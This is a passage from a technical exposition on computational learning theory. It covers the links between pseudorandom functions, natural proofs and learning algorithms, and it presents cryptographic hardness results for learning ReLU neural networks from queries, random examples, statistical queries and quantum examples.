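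Auxiliary-input PRFs lie between the two notions. Each function F_{z,s} in such a family has a public string z and a secret key s. For every efficient distinguisher and every polynomial p, there must be infinitely many strings z on which the distinguisher, given z, has advantage below 1/p(|z|) for a random s. Different distinguishers may fail on different strings. The GGM construction works for each z separately, so these families exist if there are auxiliary-input one-way functions, which every efficient inverting program fails to invert for some z.

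An auxiliary-input PRF is enough to make a class unlearnable. A learner for the class of all F_{z,s} would succeed whatever z is, so it would give a distinguisher that works for every z. A cryptographer couldn't use such a family, because it's possible that nobody knows a string z that defeats all attackers.

Constructing an auxiliary-input PRF from an unlearnable class is harder. Unlearnability means that each learner fails on some target function, but publishing a description of that target as z would reveal the function. Instead, z would have to describe a distribution of targets that is hard for the learner, and unlearnability alone doesn't provide one.

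### Random targets that are hard to predict

Blum and colleagues therefore assume that learning is hard on average. They fix a distribution of targets and a distribution of inputs, both of which small circuits can sample. A class is weakly predictable on average if some polynomial-time program, given labelled examples of a random target f, predicts f at a fresh random input with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n) for some polynomial q and infinitely many n. If a class is not weakly predictable, it yields a pseudorandom generator. The seed selects a target f and m inputs, and the output is

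x_1, …, x_m, f(x_1), …, f(x_m).

If the inputs are uniform and choosing f takes p random bits, the seed has p + mn bits and the output has mn + m bits, so the output is longer when m > p. With p = n = 128 and m = 256, the generator stretches 32,896 bits to 33,024.

The proof is another hybrid argument. The inputs in the generator's output are already random, so only the labels could distinguish the output from random bits. Suppose that a test T does distinguish them, and that the labels are replaced with random bits one at a time, starting from the last. At some position i, T's behaviour must depend on whether the label is correct when all earlier labels are correct and all later ones are random. This gives a way to predict f at a new input. The predictor puts that input in position i, uses labelled examples for the earlier positions, and runs T twice, with 0 and with 1 as the i-th label.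 If T accepts only one of the two labels, the predictor chooses that label, and otherwise it guesses at random. It beats chance by 1/polynomial, contrary to the assumption.

Since the generator outputs a list of random examples, the same proof shows that the class, with its distribution of targets, is a weak PRF when the inputs are uniform. The circuits also stay shallow, because the generator can compute all m labels in parallel. If NC1 circuits can both select the random target and evaluate it, the conversion of Ding and colleagues gives a PRF in NC1. So the converse holds for NC1 if we assume that every learner does no better than chance on a random target, and not just that every learner fails on some target.

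Assuming only that random targets are hard to predict with high accuracy, Blum and colleagues obtain a weaker result, a one-way function. Karchmer's *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if a version of PAC learning with random targets and a fixed input distribution is hard.

### Lower-bound proofs that contain a distinguisher

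Another route to a converse starts from a single program that distinguishes every function in a class from random functions. Such programs turn up inside proofs that explicit functions have no small circuits. Razborov and Rudich (1997), in *Natural Proofs*, observed that these proofs usually identify a property that the hard function has and that all functions with small circuits lack. They call the property natural, and useful against a class, if it meets three conditions:

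- **Constructivity:** a program that receives all 2^n values of a function can check the property in time polynomial in 2^n.
- **Largeness:** at least a fraction 2^(−cn) of all functions have the property, for some constant c.
- **Usefulness:** for large n, no function in the class has the property.

The proofs that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity are an example. They use the property that no way of fixing n − k of the input bits makes the function constant. Parity has this property for every k ≥ 1, and functions with small AC0 circuits lack it for a suitable k. A random function almost always has it. With n = 100 and k = 8, there are about 9 × 10^38 ways to fix 92 bits, and each leaves 256 random values, which are all equal with probability 2^(−255). So the chance that any of these ways makes the function constant is below 10^(−37). Checking every way of fixing the bits takes time 2^(O(n)),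 which satisfies constructivity.

A natural property gives a distinguisher that reads the complete truth table and guesses "random" if the property holds. It never guesses "random" for a function in the class, and it guesses "random" for a random function with probability at least 2^(−cn). The PRF with n³-bit keys described earlier keeps even this distinguisher's advantage below 2^(−n^1.5). If a class contains a PRF this secure, no natural property is useful against that class. Razborov and Rudich conclude that, if sufficiently strong generators exist, natural proofs cannot show that a problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

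Some useful properties are not natural. A counting argument shows that most functions need more than n^(log n) gates, so needing more than n^(log n) gates is a large and useful property. But under the same assumption about generators, no efficient program can recognise even a sizeable part of the functions that have it.

AC0[2] does have a natural property. The proof of Razborov's 1987 lower bound for that class uses a test that maps a function's values to the entries of a matrix and checks whether the matrix has high rank. At least half of all functions pass, and no function with AC0[2] circuits of size up to 2^(n^γ) passes, where γ > 0 depends on the depth. This explains why AC0[2] contains no PRF with subexponential security, but it doesn't yet give a learner, because the test rejects functions with small circuits without finding those circuits.

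### Extracting predictions from a yes-or-no test

Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2016) close this gap in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs*. They use the target f to build a large family of functions that all have small circuits. The natural property rejects every function in the family, and the paper shows how to extract predictions about f from these rejections.

The new functions come from a generator by Nisan and Wigderson. Suppose that f has 103 input bits. Write a random seed z of 103² = 10,609 bits into a square grid. Each polynomial p of degree at most 2 modulo the prime 103 selects one cell from every column, namely the cell in row p(r) of column r. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so their sets of cells share at most two cells. There are 103³ = 1,092,727 such polynomials. Keep 2^20 of them, call their sets of cells S_1, S_2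 and so on, and define

g_z(i) = f(the bits of z in the cells of S_i).

This is a function of a 20-bit number i. Its circuit is only somewhat larger than that of f, since it selects 103 bits of z and applies f to them. Suppose that the natural property is useful against circuits of this size on 20-bit inputs. It then fails for g_z whatever z is, but it holds for at least half of all functions on 20 bits. (If the original property is rarer, one can raise the fraction to a half by fixing some of the input bits in every possible way and checking whether any of the resulting functions has the property.)

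Let L = 2^20 be the number of sets. The learner constructs its hypothesis as follows:

1. Choose a random i, and fill the cells of the grid outside S_i with random bits.
2. For each j < i, query f at every string that could appear in S_j, whatever bits S_i holds. The two sets share at most two cells, so there are at most four such strings.
3. Choose random bits w_i, …, w_L.
4. To predict f(x), write x into the cells of S_i. The queries now give g_z(1), …, g_z(i−1). Test the property on the truth table that consists of these values followed by w_i, …, w_L. If the property fails, predict w_i, and otherwise predict the opposite bit.

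Step 2 queries at most about 4.2 million of the 2^103 possible inputs. The prediction rule works for the same reason as the predictor of Blum and colleagues. The truth table looks more like a genuine g_z if w_i is the correct next value, so if the property fails, that is evidence that w_i is correct. Averaged over all the random choices, the prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2L), which is 1/2 + 2^(−21) here.

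Such a small margin is of little use by itself, so Carmosino and colleagues apply the generator to an amplified version h of f. For AC0[2], h takes k inputs x_1, …, x_k of f and a k-bit string r, and returns the parity of the values f(x_j) for which r has a 1 in position j. A program that guessed each f(x_j) independently with 90% accuracy would predict h with probability only 1/2 + 0.9^k/2. For k = 150, the margin 0.9^k/2 is about 7 × 10^(−8), well below 2^(−21). Predicting h with a margin of 2^(−21) therefore requires more information about f than these guesses provide, and known algorithms can turn such a predictor into a circuit that computes f correctly on most inputs. The grid has to be larger to fit the longer inputs of h.

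Amplification is also why the theorem requires a class that contains AC0[2], or the analogous class AC0[p] with gates that count modulo another prime p. An AC0 circuit for f doesn't give an AC0 circuit for h, because h involves a parity.

Nisan and Wigderson designed their generator to produce random-looking output from functions that are hard to compute. Carmosino and colleagues instead apply it to a function with a small circuit, which guarantees that the output fails the test. They call this a "play-to-lose" argument.

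### How the lower bound sets the running time

The learner runs in time polynomial in L, so L should be small. But g_z has only ℓ = log2 L input bits, and its circuit must be large enough to compute f. A smaller L therefore means the natural property has to rule out circuits that are larger relative to their input length. For targets with polynomial-size circuits, the trade-off is as follows.

| Circuits on ℓ bits that the property rules out | Input length ℓ | Learner's running time |
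|---|---|---|
| every polynomial size | n^ε, for any ε > 0 | 2^(O(n^ε)) |
| size 2^(ℓ^γ) | a power of log n | quasi-polynomial |
| size 2^(γℓ) | a multiple of log n | polynomial |

Razborov's property belongs in the second row. It gives the first known learning algorithm for AC0[2], which runs in quasi-polynomial time and has error at most 1/polynomial under the uniform distribution. The third row would apply to general circuits if an efficient program could solve the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, the problem of deciding whether a given truth table has a circuit of at most a given size. Polynomial-size circuits would then be learnable from queries in polynomial time.

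*Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) notes that the queries can be non-adaptive. The learner must still choose them, because random examples would almost never include the strings it needs in step 2. Karchmer gives evidence that no general theorem can remove the queries. He considers circuits in which a majority gate combines the outputs of threshold gates. In 1993, Nisan gave a natural proof of exponential lower bounds for these circuits. Klivans and Sherstov showed that these circuits are hard to learn from random examples under arbitrary distributions if certain lattice problems are hard. A general way to convert natural proofs into learners that use only such examples would therefore solve those lattice problems.

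The method does work for targets outside the class. In *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues start from a property that fails for every function close to the class, as well as those in it. They obtain an agnostic learner, which looks for a good approximation even if no function in the class matches the target exactly.

### Combining many distinguishers into one

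A natural property works against every function in the class. The absence of PRFs guarantees only that each distribution of functions in the class has some distinguisher, which may differ between distributions. In *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, Oliveira and Santhanam (2016) use a game to combine these distinguishers.

One player picks a function from the class, and the other picks a distinguisher of limited size. The second player's payoff is the distinguisher's advantage on that function. This is 1 or 0, depending on whether the distinguisher guesses "pseudorandom" on the function, minus the probability that it guesses "pseudorandom" on a random function. If the players choose at random, the first player's strategy is a distribution over functions, and so a candidate PRF, and the second player's is a randomised distinguisher.

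Suppose there are two functions and two distinguishers. Each distinguisher guesses "pseudorandom" on a different one of the two functions and on a fifth of all random functions. Its payoff is 0.8 against its own function and −0.2 against the other, so neither distinguisher works for both. But choosing between the distinguishers with a fair coin toss gives an expected payoff of 0.3 against either function, so the first player can't lower it. If the first player chooses the two functions with equal probability, the expected payoff is also 0.3.

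By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the two players' best guarantees are always equal. So either some distribution of functions fools every distinguisher of the given size, or a single randomised distinguisher works against every function in the class.

That distinguisher might have to choose among an enormous number of circuits, but a refinement of the theorem shows that a short list is enough. If the class has N functions, the second player can choose uniformly from a list of (10 ln N)/γ² distinguishers and get a payoff at most γ below the guaranteed one. By the earlier count, the class of circuits with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs has at most about 10^6,560 members. With γ = 1/40, about 240 million distinguishers are enough for all of them. The construction of Carmosino and colleagues can then use the combined distinguisher in place of the natural property and turn it into a learner.

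### The exact time bounds

Oliveira and Santhanam's theorem covers seven standard classes: AC0, AC0[p], ACC0 (which also has gates that count modulo composite numbers), TC0, NC1, formulas and general circuits. Suppose C is one of these classes and, for every k and all large n, no PRF made up of functions with C-circuits of size n^k keeps the advantage of every distinguisher of size 2^(O(n)) below 1/10. Then, for every k and every ε > 0, learners of size 2^(n^ε) can use queries to learn every function with C-circuits of size n^k to error n^(−k).

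In the other direction, the theorem derives PRFs from unlearnability. If learners of size 2^(n^ε) fail for some ε and k, then C contains functions that look random to distinguishers of size 2^(O(n)), at least for infinitely many input lengths. The theorem bounds the advantage by 1/10 for convenience, and the same proof works with much smaller values.

These time bounds leave a large gap. If a class has no polynomial-time learner but has learners of size 2^(n^ε) for every ε, the theorem doesn't determine whether it contains a PRF secure against polynomial-time distinguishers. AC0[2] may well be such a class, since it has a quasi-polynomial learner but also contains Viola's PRF if factoring is subexponentially hard. Assuming faster distinguishers doesn't improve the result, because the learner's size comes mainly from the Nisan–Wigderson construction, as in the first row of the table.

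The PRF obtained from the game is also weaker than an ordinary PRF. Each of its functions has a small circuit, but a circuit that samples one at random may need exponential size because it has to store the list of functions. Sampling from an ordinary PRF only requires choosing a random key. The min-max theorem proves that good lists exist but gives no efficient way to find them, so both the learner and the sampler are non-uniform, meaning they may use a different circuit for each input length.

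This non-uniformity comes only from the game. If one ordinary randomised program distinguishes all functions with polynomial-size C-circuits from random functions in time 2^(O(n)), Oliveira and Santhanam obtain an ordinary randomised learner that takes time 2^(n^ε), for every ε > 0. Even a very slow learner provides such a distinguisher. Any weak learner for polynomial-size C-circuits that is faster than 2^n by a superpolynomial factor can therefore be converted into an accurate one that takes time 2^(n^ε). The conversion applies the slow learner to functions g_z with only n^ε′ input bits, for some ε′ < ε. Brute force can weakly learn every function, but it queries a 1/polynomial fraction of all inputs, so it is faster than 2^n by only a polynomial factor.

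In *Beyond Natural Proofs*, Chen, Hirahara and colleagues (2019) combine these results to show that three statements are equivalent for general polynomial-size circuits: non-uniform natural properties exist, subexponential-size circuits can learn the class, and no non-uniform PRFs have subexponential security. They also show that a lower bound that sounds much easier to prove would rule out both natural properties and efficient learning. The bound concerns the problem of telling truth tables of functions with small circuits from truth tables of functions that small circuits cannot even approximate. It would be enough to prove that this problem needs circuits slightly larger than linear in the length of the truth table. Nobody has proved this, although researchers have proved comparable bounds for other explicit problems in weaker circuit models.

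### Compression problems

The October 2026 survey by Goldberg and colleagues places these results in meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine the complexity of a given object. Typical problems include the Minimum Circuit Size Problem and deciding whether a short program can produce a given string within a time limit. These problems require only a yes-or-no answer, whereas a learner must output a hypothesis. Still, the survey collects many results that build a learner from a program that only separates structured objects from random ones, as Carmosino and colleagues do.

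The survey also compares five learning tasks, from extrapolating sequences to PAC learning that need only succeed on most targets, and relates them to the existence of cryptography. In one variant, the learner receives the code of the program that generates its labelled examples, and the survey connects the usefulness of this code to inverting one-way functions. The code is public information about how the target is generated, much like the string z of an auxiliary-input PRF.

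### PRFs that need no assumption

Proving that PRFs exist would prove P ≠ NP, but we can construct functions that provably look random to constant-depth circuits, because these circuits are much weaker than polynomial-time distinguishers. Razborov and Rudich described functions in AC0[2] that look random to every polynomial-size AC0 circuit, even one that reads the complete truth table.

*The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026) constructs functions that fool the same distinguishers but can be computed without parity gates. These functions have AC0 circuits of depth d and size 2^(n^(O(1/d))). As a result, no natural property that constant-depth circuits of size 2^(O(n)) can check will prove a lower bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))) for circuits of depth d. For depth 20 this limit is 2^(n^(7/15)), while the best known lower bound for an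 explicit function is about 2^(n^(1/19)). The security proof uses Håstad's switching lemma, which shows that fixing most inputs at random simplifies AC0 circuits. Most known lower bounds for AC0 come from properties that constant-depth circuits can check, so the lemma helps to show the limits of the methods that depend on it.

Chattopadhyay, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials*, handle distinguishers that have parity gates too. They use the Nisan–Wigderson generator for its original purpose, which requires an explicit function that is hard for the distinguishers. Low-degree polynomials approximate AC0[2] circuits, so the function must have very little correlation with such polynomials. Theirs splits the input into k blocks of ℓ bits, takes the majority of each block, and outputs the parity of the k results. They prove that its correlation with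 any polynomial of degree d modulo 2 is at most

(4d/√ℓ)^k.

For d = 10, blocks of 6,401 bits and k = 100, this is below 2^(−100). Until then, researchers knew of no explicit function of n bits whose correlation with polynomials of degree log n or more was asymptotically smaller than d/√n, which a single majority function achieves.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the resulting generator to construct PRFs that are secure against AC0[2] circuits with query access to the function. A key whose length is a power of log(ns/ε) keeps the advantage below ε for distinguishers of constant depth and size s that make n-bit queries.

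The reduction turns a learner into a distinguisher, and if the learner and its hypothesis are both constant-depth circuits with parity gates, then so is the distinguisher. So no such learner can predict these functions noticeably better than chance, whether or not P = NP. Such a learner is also limited to a constant number of rounds of adaptive queries, because its depth is constant.

The parity learner is of this kind, since it queries all n unit vectors at once and its hypothesis is a single parity gate. But the theorem's limits exclude many ordinary algorithms, such as learners that take an exact majority vote over their examples, because AC0[2] circuits cannot compute majorities.

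## Neural networks as the functions to be learned

A neural network is a circuit whose wires carry real numbers instead of bits. The learning problem is the same as for circuits, which is to efficiently approximate an unknown network from random examples or queries. Networks can simulate the TC0 circuits that compute pseudorandom functions (PRFs), so the hardness theorem should extend to networks. The proof needs an extra step because a learner can also query a network at real-valued points where the PRF is undefined.

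The networks here consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes t, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias, and outputs ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The units are arranged in hidden layers, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Since this output is a real number, researchers usually measure how well a hypothesis h approximates the target f by its squared loss, the average of (h(x) − f(x))². If f takes only the values 0 and 1, one can round h(x) to the nearer of the two. Daniely and Vardi (2021) point out in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that the rounded hypothesis has an error of at most four times the squared loss, since h must be off by at least 1/2 wherever the rounded bit is wrong. A learner with small squared loss therefore also learns in the Boolean sense.

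### Two units for one gate

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least t of its inputs are 1. If u is the number of 1s, two ReLU units compute the gate as

ReLU(u − t + 1) − ReLU(u − t).

The difference between the two units is 1 when u is t or more, and 0 when u is t − 1 or less because both units are then 0. For the majority of five bits, t is 3.

| Input | u | ReLU(u − 2) | ReLU(u − 3) | Difference |
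|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On Boolean inputs the difference is exactly 0 or 1, so no errors build up across layers. AND and OR are also threshold gates, and a NOT only changes some weights and biases. A circuit with s threshold gates in L layers therefore becomes a network with 2s units in L hidden layers. This turns a PRF in TC0 into a network of constant depth and polynomial size. Conversely, Arunachalam and colleagues recall that TC0 circuits can implement constant-depth networks of polynomial size if the weights are at most polynomially large.

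If the queries and test inputs are all Boolean, no further argument is needed, because a learner for these networks would learn the PRF.

### Queries between the Boolean inputs

When a learner can query any real point, the output can reveal far more than one bit, because it rises gradually between u = 2 and u = 3 (last row of the table).

Take a network that computes the OR of the inputs in a secret set S, which needs only the two units ReLU(u) and ReLU(u − 1), where u is the sum of the inputs in S. There are 2^n possible sets, so a learner restricted to Boolean inputs needs at least n queries to identify S. With n = 4 and S = {1, 3, 4}, a single query at the point (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16) returns

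1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16,

which is 0.1011 in binary. The digits list the members of S. The same trick works for any n if the learner can read n binary digits of the output.

The definition of a PRF covers only Boolean inputs, so it does not rule out a similar leak from a network that computes a PRF. For networks with a single hidden layer, efficient algorithms can learn the whole function from real-valued queries.

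One remedy is to round the inputs first, though a ReLU network can only do this approximately. Let sign(t) be 1 if t > 0 and 0 otherwise, and apply it to each coordinate of a real point z. A query to f(sign(z)) reveals no more than one Boolean query to f. But a ReLU network cannot compute the sign function exactly, because the network is continuous and the function jumps at 0. The network can replace the jump with a steep ramp, but a learner can still query points on the ramp, however steep it is.

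### Blanking out the ramps

Daniely and Vardi found a way round this for random examples, and Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that it also works for queries. The idea is to force the output to 0 whenever a coordinate lies on a ramp. For a small number δ > 0, define

N1(t) = [ReLU(t + δ) − ReLU(t − δ)] / (2δ),

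N2(t) = [ReLU(t + 2δ) − ReLU(t + δ) − ReLU(t − δ) + ReLU(t − 2δ)] / δ.

N1 rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at δ, and equals sign(t) outside that interval. N2 is a bump that equals 1 on the ramp and falls to 0 at distance 2δ from the origin. The new network is

F(z) = ReLU( f(N1(z_1), …, N1(z_n)) − N2(z_1) − … − N2(z_n) ).

Here is what happens to three queries if n = 3 and δ = 0.1.

| Query z | Values that reach f | Sum of the bumps | F(z) |
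|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −0.6, 1.2) | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | f(101) |
| (0.7, −0.15, 1.2) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 if f(101) = 1, otherwise 0 |
| (0.7, −0.05, 1.2) | 1, 0.25, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row f receives a value that is not a bit, and its output could depend on the key in a revealing way. But f never exceeds 1, because its top gate is a difference of two units that always lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the bump leaves at most 0, and the outer ReLU turns this into 0. So at every real point,

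F(z) = ReLU( f(sign(z)) − N2(z_1) − … − N2(z_n) ).

Because the bumps don't depend on the key, anyone with Boolean access to f can answer any query to F by rounding the point, making one Boolean query, subtracting the bumps and replacing a negative result with 0. For any δ up to 1/32, the query that revealed S above would now return only the value of the OR at 1111.

A learner for F then yields a predictor for the PRF. Suppose the test inputs are Gaussian, with each coordinate drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The predictor runs the learner, answers its queries in this way and obtains a hypothesis h. To predict f(x) at a fresh Boolean x, it draws Gaussian numbers, sets their signs to match the bits of x, and rounds the value of h at the resulting point. For n = 128 and δ = 0.0001, F(z) equals f(sign(z)) on about 98% of all inputs. If h has squared loss 1/16, rounding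 it gives the wrong value on at most a quarter of inputs where the two agree, so the predictor is right at least about 73% of the time. On a random function, no predictor does noticeably better than 50%. Making δ this small requires some weights of 10,000, which is still polynomial in n.

The rounding step and the outer ReLU each add a layer. Chen and colleagues conclude that if networks with L hidden layers can compute a PRF, no efficient learner that can query arbitrary real points can learn networks with L + 2 hidden layers to within a small constant squared loss. Using the four-layer threshold circuits of Krause and Lucks, this hardness result holds for six hidden layers under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, and it holds for some constant number of layers under learning with errors (LWE). As far as Chen and colleagues know, this was the first hardness result for queries over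 a continuous domain.

The same step applies to deeper circuits. The NC1 PRFs of Ding and colleagues give networks of logarithmic depth that are hard to learn with queries if LWE, learning parity with noise or computational Diffie–Hellman is hard. The GGM construction gives hard-to-learn networks of polynomial depth from any one-way function. Using this method to show hardness for fewer than six layers would require a PRF in shallower circuits, and nobody knows whether three layers of threshold gates can compute one.

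### Shallower networks and random examples

If the learner gets only random examples, weak PRFs are enough to show that learning is hard, and very shallow networks can compute some of them. Daniely and Vardi start from pseudorandom generators in which each output bit applies a fixed rule P to a constant number k of randomly chosen bits of an n-bit seed. They assume that for every constant s, some choice of k and P gives n^s output bits that look random, even to an efficient program that knows which seed bits each output uses.

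This becomes a learning problem when the seed is the key and the choice of positions is the input. If the seed is 10110 and the input names positions 4, 1 and 5, the label is P(1, 1, 0). For a fixed seed, an OR of at most 2^k conjunctions can compute this label. A learner that can make queries could work out the seed by changing one position at a time, so the method applies only to learning from random examples.

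For Gaussian inputs, each block of n real numbers is used to encode one position. Each number counts as a 0 with probability 1/n and as a 1 otherwise. If the block contains exactly one 0, which happens about 37% of the time, the place of that 0 is the position. The probability that every one of the k blocks contains exactly one 0 is about e^(−k), or 0.7% for k = 5. The target is 0 on inputs that don't encode k different positions, and bumps again make it 0 on inputs with numbers near the boundary between 0 and 1. Daniely and Vardi conclude that no efficient learner achieves squared loss 1/n on all networks with three layers of ReLUs, counting one at the output. This is weaker than the result for queries, which rules out a constant loss. Since most labels are 0 here, a constant hypothesis already has a small loss.

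Chen and colleagues save a layer by using learning with rounding (LWR), the problem in which rounding replaces the random errors of LWE. The input is a vector x of numbers modulo q, the key is a vector w, and the label is ⟨w, x⟩ modulo q, rounded to one of p levels. The label depends only on the ordinary integer ⟨w, x⟩, which lies in a known range, so a single hidden layer can compute it as a zigzag function of that integer. The parity of four bits works in the same way. If u is the number of 1s, the parity is

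ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − 1) + 2·ReLU(u − 2) − 2·ReLU(u − 3),

which is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for u = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. With the numbers modulo q written in binary, this makes networks with one hidden layer hard to learn from uniformly random Boolean examples if LWR is hard.

For Gaussian inputs, the rounding step brings the number of hidden layers to two, and the outer ReLU would make it three. Chen and colleagues replace the outer ReLU with a combination of terms that cancel. For two coordinates with bump values s_1 and s_2 and any function g,

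g(s_1, s_2) − g(1, s_2) − g(s_1, 1) + g(1, 1)

is 0 whenever s_1 or s_2 is 1, and a weighted sum in the output can compute it. For n coordinates this pattern would have 2^n terms. They therefore use a shorter formula that cancels only if at most m coordinates are on a ramp, where m grows very slowly with n, and they make the ramps so narrow that a random input almost never has more. The networks still have n^(O(m)) units, slightly more than a polynomial. Chen and colleagues must therefore assume that LWR takes slightly more than polynomial time. A learner with queries could deliberately put more than m coordinates on ramps, where the formula guarantees nothing.

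Their 2022 paper left open whether an efficient algorithm can learn all networks with one hidden layer from noiseless Gaussian examples. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that learning these networks is hard when each label has Gaussian noise of polynomially small size, under the lattice assumption that a continuous version of LWE is hard. They first show that a single unit with a periodic output is hard to learn, then derive the result for ReLU networks from that.

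### Learners that use only averages

Another kind of lower bound needs no cryptographic assumption but applies to fewer algorithms. In the statistical-query model, the learner submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and gets back the average of φ(x, f(x)) over all inputs, to within a tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Many learning algorithms can work this way, including gradient descent when it averages the gradient over the data.

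Chen and colleagues prove that learning networks with two hidden layers to polynomially small squared loss under Gaussian inputs takes more than polynomially many statistical queries, unless the tolerance τ is negligible. Their first proof uses hidden parities. A statistical-query algorithm needs on the order of 2^n · τ² queries to distinguish a parity on n bits from random labels, which is about 3 × 10^32 queries for n = 128 and τ = 0.001.

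This enormous number is weak evidence that the networks are hard for other algorithms to learn. A learner that sees individual examples can keep only those in which the last coordinate lies on the outer edge of a bump and all the others lie clear of the bumps. On these inputs the network's output is the parity of the sign pattern multiplied by a known positive number, so the learner can read off the parity and find the hidden set by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues call the bound "somewhat unconvincing" for this reason, and give a second proof with the LWR functions, for which nobody knows such a shortcut. The statistical-query bound for those functions is also unconditional, but extending it to all efficient algorithms requires assuming that LWR is hard.

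Many researchers had expected that noise would be necessary for such a bound, because of an observation by Vempala and Wilmes. If any two functions in a finite class differ at almost every input, as real-valued functions often do, the learner can ask for the fraction of examples (x, y) for which y = g(x) for some g in the first half of the class. The answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 otherwise. By repeatedly halving the remaining candidates this way, the learner can identify one of 2^128 functions with 128 queries. Evaluating the query function may take exponential time, but the model counts only queries. This method fails on the networks of Chen and colleagues because any two of them agree on a substantial fraction of inputs.

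Daniely and Vardi note that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after individual examples, falls outside the statistical-query model. The cryptographic results still apply to it, as they do to any other polynomial-time algorithm.

### Quantum learners

A quantum learner may receive quantum examples, each a superposition of the pairs (x, f(x)) for all inputs x. Under the uniform distribution, the learner can use a few of these to sample a parity, each with probability equal to its squared correlation with the target f. If the target is a parity, the learner can find it from a few examples. Bshouty and Jackson used this method to learn DNF formulas in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do with classical random examples.

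Arunachalam and colleagues show that if Ring-LWE is hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time quantum learner can even weakly learn TC0 under the uniform distribution. The same holds for constant-depth neural networks on Boolean inputs. They also rule out efficient quantum learners for AC0, but only by assuming that Ring-LWE in dimension d takes more than 2^(O(d^(1/η))) time for every constant η > 2.

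Anthropic's quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm contradicts that stronger assumption for the rings it covers, but not the weaker assumption behind the TC0 result. A third result of Arunachalam and colleagues uses LWE without a ring. It rules out polynomial-time quantum learners for two-layer threshold circuits, but only learners that must succeed under every distribution.

### Rounding that absorbs the noise

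The hardness of LWR is less well established than that of LWE. The best known proof that LWR with p levels is as hard as LWE with errors of size up to B requires a modulus q of at least the order of mBp, where m is the number of examples. With B = 8 and p = 2, a million examples require a modulus of about 16 million, ignoring constant factors. A learning theorem must fix the networks first and then allow any polynomial number of examples. The networks' size depends on q, so q can't grow with m, and Chen and colleagues have to assume directly that LWR is hard.

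*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) removes the limit on the number of examples by rounding differently. The key is a vector s of N numbers modulo a prime q. Each input is a uniformly random d × N matrix M, so Ms is a vector of d numbers modulo q. To get the label, one computes certain sums and differences of the entries of Ms as ordinary integers, divides each by q, rounds down, and adds the results modulo q.

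For q = d = 3 and Ms = (x_1, x_2, x_3), the integers are x_1 + x_3, −x_1 + x_2 + x_3 and −x_2 + x_3. For the vector (2, 0, 1), they are 3, −1 and 1. Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives 1, −1 and 0, which add up to the label 0. Adding the vector v = (2, 1, 1) modulo 3 raises every label by 1. For example, adding v to (2, 0, 1) gives (1, 1, 2), whose integers are 3, 2 and 1 and whose label is 1. Every vector can therefore be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector with label 0 and a multiple of v.

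This lets the security proof hide the errors of LWE inside the rounding. Suppose that one has a random matrix A and the noisy values b = As + e, where the error e is uniformly random among the vectors with label 0. Choose a random label y, and a random vector a in the hope that ⟨a, s⟩ = 1. Then the matrix

M = (b + y·v)aᵀ − A

satisfies Ms = e + y·v, so its label is exactly y. Someone who doesn't know s has thus produced a correct noiseless example from a noisy one, and M is uniformly random. The guess for a is right with probability 1/q, and a wrong guess gives labels that are independent of M. A program that distinguishes Qian's labels from random ones therefore also breaks this version of LWE, with an advantage smaller by a factor of about q.

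The errors in standard LWE are Gaussian, and most of the paper is about making them nearly uniform on the vectors with label 0. The reduction multiplies A and b by a random invertible matrix and adds a random offset to b, without knowing the errors. It can make the remaining deviation from uniform smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial. One can choose this accuracy after learning how many examples the attacker uses. The functions don't depend on that choice, so they are secure for every polynomial number of examples.

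Regev's earlier reduction connects LWE to worst-case lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. An efficient program that distinguished the labels from random numbers would yield a quantum algorithm that approximately solves these problems for every lattice. The proof checker Lean has verified this reduction. The lattices have no ring structure, so Anthropic's algorithm does not apply to them.

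A network with two hidden layers can compute the labels. In the first layer, pairs of ReLU units act as threshold gates that count how many multiples of q an integer has reached, which gives the rounded quotient. The second layer reduces the total modulo q with a zigzag function and divides it by q, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The inputs are uniform on a grid of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1.

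Suppose a learner achieves squared loss 1/100 on these networks with probability at least 2/3. Qian tests the learner's hypothesis on 10,000 fresh examples. After allowing for rounding, a successful run has an expected loss of at most 0.012, but on random labels no hypothesis has an expected loss below about 0.074, so a threshold of 0.05 separates the two cases. Therefore, if the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time learner, classical or quantum, can learn networks with two hidden layers from noiseless random examples.

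The result does not extend to queries. If a learner queries the matrix whose i-th column is v and whose other entries are 0, then Ms = s_i·v and the label is s_i, so N such queries recover the whole key. The parameters are also far too large for any real network. With a key of 126 numbers, q exceeds 2^464 and an input has more than 2^1,140 entries. Qian expects that a more careful proof could reduce the parameters.

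The following table lists the cryptographic results, which exclude every polynomial-time learner of the stated kind.

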